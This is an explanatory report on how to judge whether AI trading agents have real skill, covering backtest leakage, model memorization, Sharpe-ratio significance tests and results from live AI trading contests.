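Low profits can mean that AI trades badly or that many good AI traders are competing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be better than the best human traders by 2028. AI funds as a group then earn no alpha that year. The forecaster might have given this result a 90% probability if AI was still worse than the best human traders, and 80% if AI was better but widely available. The likelihood ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89, so the forecaster's estimate falls only from 20% to about 18%.

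A year without alpha would be much stronger evidence against a claim that one firm will be far ahead and will publish its returns. If that claim were true, the probability of such a year might be 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.11, and confidence in the claim would fall from 20% to about 3%. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a forecast should specify how many firms will have the technology. Zero alpha would also be strong evidence against the most ambitious definition of dominance, in which AI-run capital takes most of the available profit.

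High profits are ambiguous too. They may come from luck or market exposure, from weak competition, or from a strategy too small to matter.

More accurate prices would be a useful second sign of wide adoption, but accuracy has to be defined. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) presents a model in which investors with better AI learn more from public records and rely less on their private clues. Prices then reveal more of the AI's analysis to investors who could not do it themselves, but they reveal about 16% less new private information by one measure. In a related simulation with neural networks, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as more investors adopted it, because prices already contained much of what the stronger model would have found.

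*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (2026) also finds a limit to how informative prices can become. Its traders are tempted to rely on the price and ignore their private information, but this works only while enough others still use theirs.

Comparing an older and a newer model in the same market over the same period is a better way to separate the effects of capability and competition. If the older model's profit falls, the market has probably become harder, while the gap between the two models' profits shows how much the extra capability adds. When Lopez-Lira and Tang made this comparison on their headlines, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio over the whole period of 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did better even though its own results were getting worse.

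## What tests on past market data can show

A model released next year can't trade live on this year's market, but a backtest can run it and an older model on the same past days. A backtest can also simulate years of trading in hours. But it is easier to do well in a backtest than in a real market, because the model or the person who designed the test may already know what happened in that period.

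### How a backtest of an LLM agent works

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The agent starts with $100,000. After every fifth trading day, a program writes a prompt that describes the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and recent returns and headlines for 56 large US companies. The model replies with a list of orders, which the simulator fills at the next day's opening price, deducting trading costs. The model replies about 50 times per simulated year.

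The program has to leave out everything that nobody knew at the time of each decision, which is harder than it sounds.

### How a backtest flatters the agent

A model tested on past market data may have learned what happened in that period from its training data. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It gave the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25.

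What a model remembers from training does not always improve its trading. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when Wang showed it the real company names. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) did find an effect in agents that trade around company earnings announcements. In the period covered by its training data, an agent built on Google's Gemini had an alpha 0.30 percentage points higher per announcement when the company was named. After that period, naming the company lowered its alpha by 0.22 points.

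Future news can leak into a backtest even if the model hasn't memorized it. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so the simulated trader can use an announcement made at 16:05 to buy at the 16:00 closing price, before the market has reacted. Wang tested a rule that buys after a company beats expectations and sells short after it misses them. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline was withheld until its publication and each trade was made at the next opening price. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed.

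A test can also make an agent look better than it is if it includes only shares of companies that survived and grew. The 56 companies in Wang's test are large today. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

Short or hand-picked periods make it easier to find a good result. Developers tested the LLM trading system FinMem on five shares over six months, and another, TradingAgents, on three shares over three months, according to *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025). FinMem's developers reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o.

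Some backtests also ignore trading costs. *Introducing SharpeBench* (Toca, 2026) cites an audit in which only one of 19 studies of LLM trading included them. These costs can determine whether a strategy that trades often is profitable. In Wang's data, GPT-5.6 Luna rated how positive the headlines were, and its ratings slightly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-rated shares changed every day, and a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would have wiped out the profit.

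The last problem concerns validation, in which a developer sets aside some data to choose between versions of a model before the final test. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes a test on futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. The agents built models to predict how the contracts would rank by return over roughly the next 20 trading days. The correct answers for two consecutive days share 19 of their 20 daily returns. If an agent picks its validation days at random, most of them will be close to days in the training data, and a model can score well by repeating a nearby day's answer.

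In 26 of 28 runs by Everesteer, the score on random validation days was more than 0.2 above the score on later private data, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026). The score is a rank correlation, so this is a very large error. For comparison, *AlphaPilot* (2026), a system with strong simulated returns on Chinese shares, had a rank correlation of only 0.06. When the validation days were in chronological order, the median validation score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private score. Everesteer had hidden all names and dates, so hiding them does not prevent this kind of leak.

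### KTD-Fin: ten models trade disguised shares

The Tsinghua test of ten models on Chinese shares is called KTD-Fin. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Knowing to Doing* that it covered 548 trading days from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026, or about 27 months. Klement gave the same dates but mistakenly called it a 16-month test.

Each agent started with 1 million yuan and could buy shares in any of the 300 companies in the CSI 300 index. The agent had six research tools, which supplied prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Trading costs were 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

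The test has four levels of masking, which means disguising the data so that a model can't use its memory:

- The agent sees real company names and real dates.
- Aliases such as "asset_0006" replace the names.
- Day numbers replace the dates.
- Both names and dates are disguised.

The returns and other figures stay the same at every level of disguise. To test the strictest level, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the company and date behind 200 disguised samples. The best model had the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. Random guesses among 300 companies would succeed about 1.7% of the time, so the disguise is imperfect. But no model identified both the company and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

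Masking names and dates changed how the agents explained their trades. One model, Step-3.5-Flash, called the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" when it could see the name, and justified another purchase by citing a price jump on 18 October that was not in its data. With masking, it cited only numbers and rankings.

The effect on profit was smaller. In ten shorter periods of about two months each, masking lowered the median returns of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, and raised that of Step-3.5-Flash by 0.3 points. All four models had negative median returns even when they saw the real names, so whatever they remembered was not enough to make money.

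For the main test, all ten models traded at the strictest level. Zhu and colleagues then divided each return into three parts. For every day, they estimated the return common to all shares and the extra return that went with each of nine styles, such as high volatility or a price near its 52-week high. The part that neither explains is stock selection:

stock selection = share's return − common return − Σ (style exposure × return to that style)

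Suppose the common return on one day is 0.5%, and shares earn another 0.2% for each standard deviation by which their volatility exceeds the average. A share two standard deviations above average should return 0.9%. If it returns 0.6%, its stock-selection return is −0.3%. An agent with a tenth of its money in that share loses 0.03 percentage points to poor selection that day.

The table shows the results over the whole test, in percent. The CSI 300 returned 36.9%.

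| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
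| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The three parts do not add up to the total return because the total comes from each model's median run and includes compounding, while the parts are averages over several runs. For GPT-5.5, the parts add up to only 36.9%. Compounding alone probably can't explain such a large gap, which suggests that the model's runs differed widely.

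Market and style together added between 47 and 71 points to the return of every model, including the two that lost money. Almost all the difference between good and bad results came from stock selection, and the best model's selection return over 27 months was practically zero. The four worst models also traded the most. Gemini and GLM traded about 100 times the value of their portfolios each year, which would cost roughly 10% a year at the simulated charges.

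Choosing the right style can also be a skill. An agent that predicted a good period for volatile shares would deserve credit, but this method would attribute the gain to style. The LLMs as a group favoured volatile shares that had recently risen, and a single period can't show whether they predicted that these shares would do well or tend to pick them regardless.

Zhu and colleagues also ran 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on data up to 2022, through the same simulator, and 14 beat the index. The best returned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, but with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02 against Qwen's 1.13 (both calculated without subtracting a risk-free rate). The paper does not give stock-selection returns for these models, so market and style exposure may explain their results too. They are still harder for an LLM to beat than the index, and they are cheaper to run than an LLM.

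### Long tests and clean tests

Li and colleagues built a much longer test, FINSABER, covering 2004 to 2024. It draws shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. Several selection rules each pick between 63 and 91 companies over the two decades, and the agent decides when to buy and sell each one. The table compares two LLM agents with buying and holding the same shares, and with ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts prices from past prices.

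| Method | Yearly return, random shares | Sharpe ratio | Yearly return, recent winners | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return in the table, 14.0%, but a low Sharpe ratio. Its alpha on those shares was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35, so luck could easily account for it. The agents also adjusted their risk badly, holding too little in years when the market rose strongly and too much in years when it fell.

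FINSABER does not disguise companies or dates, and its agents ran on models of the GPT-4o generation, whose training data covered most of the test period. That should have helped the two agents, so their poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been. FINSABER is therefore strong evidence against those agents, but it provides little evidence about models released since.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, used only days after the models' training data ended. Its agents traded shares in 20 large US companies over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. The paper's summary says that most models struggled to beat buying and holding the same shares, but its results show that 8 of the 13 models earned more than the 0.4% return from buy-and-hold. The best earned 2.5%.

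That 2.1-point lead means little over four months. GPT-OSS-120B's returns on the same 20 companies had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs. Returns also varied with the number of companies. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% with five to choose from, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with thirty.

### Results from 2026

Wang's tests come closest to a rerun with late-2026 models. The models tested include GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and three older models. The 91 runs cover the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026, with names and dates hidden in some runs. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

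For each stock an agent traded, Wang also substituted a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The agents' trades beat 54% of these random versions on average, compared with the 50% expected from an agent without skill. Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to returns. In 2026, a simple trend-following rule earned 19.0%, while no model averaged more than 8.1% with names and dates hidden.

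These were small and mid-size models, so the largest models from AI labs might do better. A single run could also have missed real skill, because only an alpha of about 14% a year or more would have been distinguishable from luck.

JPMorgan obtained a more favourable result in July 2026 with eight agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*, the agents classify the state of the economy, for example as stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), and divide money between types of asset accordingly. All eight beat both the bank's own rules-based model and a standard benchmark portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026).

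*AI Portfolio Management Agents Beat the 60/40 Portfolio* (Cezara, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that AI agents beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year in a 20-year test, with lower volatility. If the 60/40 portfolio earned 7% a year, $100 would grow to $387 over 20 years, and an extra 0.7 points a year would make it $441. But 0.7 points may be the lead of the best agent rather than a typical one, and the eight agents' results are not independent because all were tested on the same 20 years.

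A model's memory of past markets is a bigger concern, because an economic crisis is harder to disguise than a company's name. A model that recognises the autumn of 2008 from interest rates and unemployment figures can recall what happened next instead of forecasting it. JPMorgan's strategists cautioned that the simulations did not prove that AI can consistently beat markets, and wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent".

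Some tests on recent data have produced good results. *AlphaPilot* trains an LLM to search for formulas that predict share returns, instead of asking it to trade. Between July 2025 and March 2026, its portfolios returned 42.9% on CSI 300 companies, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.46, and 54.2% on the smaller companies of the CSI 500. One would expect a specialised system like this to do better than a chatbot. However, its lead over the CSI 500 index was 18.2%, so much of that return came from a rising market, and nine months is a short test.

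A paper by Steven Edwards shows that even a significant alpha can be misleading. Edwards asked an LLM to pick shares in the role of 100 investors, then tested the combined picks on data from after the model's training. The portfolio returned 29.5% a year, with a statistically significant alpha of 9.65%, according to QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026). But the 100 investors hardly differed from one another, and a request that assigned no role produced 92% of the same picks. The picks were mostly very large technology companies, chosen just before enthusiasm for AI pushed up their prices.

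QuantPedia concludes that the gain did not come from skill at picking shares. If so, the standard factors did not account for the boom in AI shares, and the calculation counted the unexplained return as alpha.

### What a clean backtest can establish

A backtest is good at measuring the effect of one change to an agent, because a tester can run the agent over the same days with and without the change. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions that asked for at least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. The share of the agent's money in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. A builder can rely on that result much more than on a return, because it concerns whether the agent follows instructions rather than what the market will do next.

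A backtest can also rule out weak agents without risking money. If an agent can't beat an index fund in a test that includes its own training period, there is little reason to let it trade with real money.

Testers can check for some leaks. Wang's method replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether anything the agent saw up to that day has changed. If it has, information from the future was reaching the agent. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them when it used days on which the agent made decisions. With other days, it missed most of the leaks planted in the 2026 runs. The method cannot detect what the model remembers.

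Even without leaks, a good test result is weak evidence of future profit. The simulator fills orders at historical prices, sometimes adjusted for the estimated effect of the agent's orders, but no other trader reacts to the agent or copies it. Market conditions may also change, as they would for Edwards's portfolio if technology shares fell. And people who try many agents tend to publish the best one. This selection may explain some of the early decline in the share patterns that McLean and Pontiff studied.

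Suppose 5% of new trading agents have a lasting edge. Suppose also that agents with an edge produce a good backtest 80% of the time, and those without one do so 20% of the time, through luck or unnoticed exposure. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so a good backtest raises the chance that an agent has an edge from 5% to about 17%, and a poor one lowers it to about 1%. These inputs are illustrative, but when few agents have an edge, most of those with good backtests will not have one.

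Showing that AI dominates trading would also require comparing it with the best human traders, but these backtests compare the agents only with indexes, formulas and other models. A masked test could include professional traders, because without knowing the company or year, they would have to rely on the same numbers as the model.

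## How long a trading record must be to separate skill from luck

Live trading avoids leakage, but a live record takes time to build, and luck outweighs skill over short periods. Suppose a trader's expected return is 10% a year above the risk-free rate, with annual volatility of 20%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over two weeks, skill adds about 0.4% to the account on average, while luck typically moves it by 3.9% in either direction.

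### From the Sharpe ratio to a significance test

A t-statistic is the number of standard errors between an average and zero. For n daily returns above the risk-free rate, with average m and standard deviation s, it is

t = m / (s/√n) = (m/s) × √n

The ratio m/s is a daily Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is therefore just a rescaled t-statistic, a fact of which most practitioners seem unaware, according to Pav, in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*. A year has about 252 trading days, so the annual Sharpe ratio is (m/s) × √252. Substituting this into the formula gives

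t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader with no skill and no factor exposures has a 2.5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Reaching that threshold takes about 1 year with an observed Sharpe ratio of 2, about 3.8 years with a ratio of 1, and about 15 years with a ratio of 0.5.

The rule assumes that returns are independent, that the trader's true average and volatility stay constant, and that there are enough returns for their average to be roughly normally distributed. The tester must also choose the trader and the length of the test in advance. A tester who stops as soon as t reaches 1.96 will pass too many unskilled traders. Returns are often not independent, which is one reason *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) warns against annualizing a monthly Sharpe ratio by simply multiplying it by √12. If each month's return has a correlation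 of 0.2 with the previous month's, the record needs to be about 50% longer.

A trader whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 has only a 50% chance of passing the test after 3.8 years, because luck pushes the observed ratio above or below 1 about equally often. A test's power is the probability that it detects real skill. For 80% power, the true Sharpe ratio times √years has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, which takes about 7.8 years for a ratio of 1.

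Low power also makes a pass less convincing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trading agents have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest have no skill. After 3.8 years, about 25 of the skilled agents and 24 of the 950 unskilled ones pass, so nearly half of the agents that pass are lucky. The 2.5% error rate is the chance that an unskilled agent passes, so it doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 97.5% chance of being skilled. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion as one of five common errors in using the ratio.

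AI companies replace their leading models within months, so few models will stay in use long enough for a 7.8-year test. A developer can keep one trading system running and put each new model into it, but the record then measures the whole series of models.

A single trader in a two-week contest would need an observed annualized Sharpe ratio of 10 to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, because two weeks are 0.038 years and the square root of that is 0.196. With a volatility of 40% a year, that means a gain of about 15% in two weeks.

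### Picking the winner

Contests usually draw attention to the winner, whose result is biased upward because it was selected for being the highest. The best of eight independent traders with no skill will finish about 1.4 standard errors above zero on average. Over two weeks, that is an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 7, or a gain of 11% at 40% annualized volatility. If the eight hold similar shares, the winner's lead will be smaller, but all of them may finish well above or below zero.

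A trading model can rank first in one period and near the bottom in the next. In a simulation for *CN-Buzz2Portfolio*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs the daily trending news and had them divide money among 14 Chinese industry funds. Qwen3-Max-Think had the highest Sharpe ratio in 2024, at 1.52, but the second lowest in the first half of 2025, at 0.45. The rank correlation between the nine models' Sharpe ratios in the two periods was about −0.14. Nine models are too few to show that the order reversed, but choosing a model by its 2024 result would not have helped.

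Luck is harder to rule out when more strategies are tried. Harvey and Liu (2015) calculate in *Backtesting* that if ten unskilled strategies each have a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. They also cite a finding that seven attempts are enough to produce a two-year backtest with a Sharpe ratio of about 1 from strategies that earn nothing.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's is slightly more lenient. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. Both limit the chance of even one false discovery. A third method, BHY, limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. In Harvey and Liu's example of six strategies, five have p-values below 0.05 before any correction. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under BHY.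 A fund that spreads money over many strategies can tolerate a few false discoveries and may prefer BHY. Testing a claim that one particular AI dominates trading requires one of the stricter methods, because a single mistake would make the claim false.

These corrections reduce mediocre Sharpe ratios by a much larger percentage than very high ones. Investors often halve a backtest's Sharpe ratio as a rule of thumb. Harvey and Liu show that a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, if it is the best of 200 independent attempts, is only as convincing as a ratio of 0.32 from a single attempt, a cut of nearly 60%.

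Bonferroni's correction is too strict when strategies hold similar shares, because tests of those strategies are not independent. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes an alternative, the Reality Check, which repeatedly resamples the returns of every strategy to see how well the best one would do by luck. The paper also warns that a strategy can pass every such test and still have a different Sharpe ratio when other software simulates it.

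### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combined the correction for picking the winner with one for returns that are not normally distributed. The first step is to calculate a hurdle, the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N unskilled strategies would be expected to show:

hurdle = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The function z(p) gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then compares the winner's ratio, SR, with the hurdle:

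DSR = Φ[(SR − hurdle) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Skewness is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises with the frequency of extreme returns. All Sharpe ratios in the formulas are per period, for example per day.

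Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a trading agent for a year, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5. That is 2.5/√252 = 0.1575 a day. If the versions differ only by luck, √V is about 1/√252, or 0.063. The expression in square brackets is 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.088 = 1.90, so the hurdle is 0.1197 a day, or 1.90 a year. With normal returns,

DSR = Φ[(0.1575 − 0.1197) × √251 / 1.006] = Φ(0.59) = 0.72

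The usual pass mark is 0.95, so the winner fails, although its t-statistic of 2.5 would have passed an ordinary test. The same result means less the more versions the developer tried:

| Versions tried | Hurdle, annual Sharpe ratio | DSR of a winner with a ratio of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.49 |

As with a p-value, a DSR of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance that the agent has skill.

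The number of attempts, N, is the hardest input to know because people forget or hide failures. In *What survives honest evaluation* (2026), an LLM searches for trading strategies and a single program evaluates and records every candidate, so the count is complete. Similar versions should count as fewer attempts, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimated number of independent trials instead of the total. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the DSR to 901 variants of a rule for trading Pepsi shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best variant had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423, which means it fell slightly short of the hurdle.

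A more direct protection is to hold back a test period that nobody sees until all choices are final. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues did this in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tested AI models that read company news. They fixed their analysis in advance and looked at the results for January to July 2026 only once. In the last quarter of 2025, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's price moves, with a t-statistic of 3.6. In the sealed period, the correlation fell to 0.020 and the t-statistic to 1.7. Trading rules with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the earlier data also failed in the sealed period.

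Dehkordi and colleagues had logged 545 variants, which set the hurdle for their 139-day record at a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of their planned strategies cleared it after costs. A hurdle that high would also have rejected many strategies with real skill, so the result does not show that the news signal was worthless.

### What shortens the wait

A trader who makes many small independent bets can prove skill sooner than one who makes a few large ones. To tell a 53% success rate on even-odds bets from 50%, with 80% power, a tester needs

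n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03]² ≈ 2,200 bets

A trader who makes ten bets a day needs about ten months to build a record long enough to separate skill from luck, and one who makes one bet a week needs 42 years. But ten bets on technology shares on the same day tend to win or lose together. If their average correlation is 0.3, they provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent bets, and the trader needs more than three years instead of ten months.

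Running a model many times adds little evidence, because all the runs face the same prices and news and the model tends to make similar choices. A rally in the shares it tends to buy raises the returns of every run. By the same formula, ten runs with a correlation of 0.8 between them are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent runs. Repeated runs do average out the randomness in the model's answers, which can be large, but they cannot show how the model would do in a different market.

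Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models, because luck that affects both cancels out. Suppose one model has a true Sharpe ratio of 2.5 and the other 2.0. If their returns are uncorrelated, detecting the difference with 80% power takes 2 × 2.8² / 0.5² ≈ 63 years. If they trade the same shares on the same days and their returns have a correlation of 0.95, it takes about three years. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) recommends testing such differences by resampling blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the links between one day's returns and the next day's.

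Comparing an AI with a top hedge fund will be slow if they hold different positions, because their returns may then have little in common. Having both trade the same assets under the same risk limits would speed up the comparison.

Removing factor exposures from a fund's returns shortens the record needed, much as the AIVAT correction does in poker. Suppose a fund has an alpha of 5 points a year and a volatility of 20%, and market movements account for 90% of the variance in its returns. Detecting the alpha in the raw returns would take about 126 years. Without the market movements, the remaining volatility is 6.3%, and detection takes about 13 years. Returns from a factor left out of the calculation will still look like skill, as those from the boom in AI shares did in Edwards's test.

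### Fat tails and hidden crashes

Some strategies, such as selling insurance against a market crash, earn a little most of the time and occasionally lose a lot. In *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, Bailey and López de Prado calculated how much longer a record must be when its returns are skewed or have fat tails (frequent extreme values). With normal monthly returns, an observed annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is 1.96 standard errors above zero after about 4.1 years. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 15, reaching that level takes about 7.3 years.

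That correction works only if the record contains some of the bad months. A strategy might have a 1 in 60 chance each month of losing 60%, and otherwise earn 1% on average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Its true average return would be slightly below zero. Yet it would have a 55% chance of going three years without a crash, and would then show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 and a t-statistic of about 6. The skewness in those three years would be close to zero, so the deflated Sharpe ratio would not reveal the crash risk. A tester has to examine the trader's holdings and estimate how a crash would affect them.

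Turbulent days also tend to come in clusters, which makes the usual margins of error unreliable. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that accounts for this clustering. But according to KUST Review, the ordinary statistical framework may no longer apply when extreme returns are frequent enough.

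### The smallest skill each test can detect

The table assumes independent, roughly normal returns with no factor exposures. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for eight traders. The two-week figures are somewhat too low, because with ten daily returns the threshold is 2.26 standard errors instead of 1.96.

| Length of test | Observed Sharpe ratio needed to pass | True Sharpe ratio with an 80% chance of passing | The same, for one of eight traders |
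|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10.0 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| 3 months | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

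## Results of AI models trading in live markets

Most live tests of AI models have lasted only a few weeks. Some use real money, while others use paper accounts, which follow live prices without placing real orders.

### Contests of two weeks to two months

In the first season of Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

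| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Together, the six models lost about 30% of their money. Nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang, said the lab had deliberately made the test hard. The models received only numerical market data, which language models handle poorly, and could trade only a few assets. Nof1's write-up, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, focuses on whether the models followed simple risk rules and acknowledges the limits of a single run.

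The four later competitions in US technology shares ran side by side over the same two weeks, ending on 3 December 2025. Eight models each traded under four sets of instructions, including "Monk Mode" and "Max Leverage", for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. Only six accounts finished in profit, and about a third of the money was lost. Grok 4.20 won by turning $10,000 into $14,673, according to the news site AIGazine. AIGazine also reported that Grok's four accounts held four of the top six places partway through, so its success did not depend on one set of instructions. But the four accounts traded on the same days and may have held similar shares, so they are closer to one good result than to four. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Sina review from late November 2026, covers only these two seasons, so there seems to have been no further season.

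*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model received prices and news, then divided one simulated portfolio among 15 large US shares and cash, and another among ten Polymarket questions. All 21 made money on shares, between 1.8% and 6.3%. The results include no index for comparison, so a rising market may explain all the gains. On Polymarket, 17 lost money, and the median loss was 22%. The formula for returns deducts no trading costs, so real accounts would have done worse.

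Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, compared six models with an index in three markets. The models had to search for news themselves.

| Market | Period in 2025 | Index | Best model | Models ahead of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 shares | 1 October to 7 November | 1.9% | MiniMax-M2, 9.6% | 3 of 6 |
| Large Shanghai shares | 1 October to 7 November | 1.7% | MiniMax-M2, 1.3% | 0 of 6 |
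| Cryptocurrencies | 1 to 14 November | −14.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1, −12.2% | 1 of 6 |

DeepSeek lost less than the cryptocurrency index partly because it kept up to 41% of its money in cash.

Agent Market Arena paired each of five models with four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and division of labour. Each of the 20 combinations traded shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, as well as bitcoin and ether, once a day in August and September 2025. Only 23 of the 80 results beat buying and holding the same asset, and 16 of those were for BioMarin, whose shares fell 6.9%. None of the combinations beat holding Tesla, which rose 46.9%. These figures come from a table in *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), and they do not support the paper's conclusion that agents consistently outperformed buying and holding.

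The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a more recent test on currencies, in which ten models each managed $100,000 for six weeks from April 2026. They could trade major currency pairs, the S&P 500 and precious metals, and could use borrowed money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports returns from +9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, although one passage lists Kimi K2.5 as the best performer. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even.

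The next table applies the record-length test to the best entry in each contest. Where an organiser's results don't include volatility, the last column shows the highest volatility at which the result would pass.

| Contest | Length | Entries | Best return | Annual Sharpe ratio needed | Sharpe ratio of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 16 days | 6 | 22.3% | 9.4 | Passes if volatility was below 50% |
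| Alpha Arena, US shares | 2 weeks | 32 | 46.7% | 10.0 | Passes if volatility was below 105% |
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 50 trading days | 21 | 6.3% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
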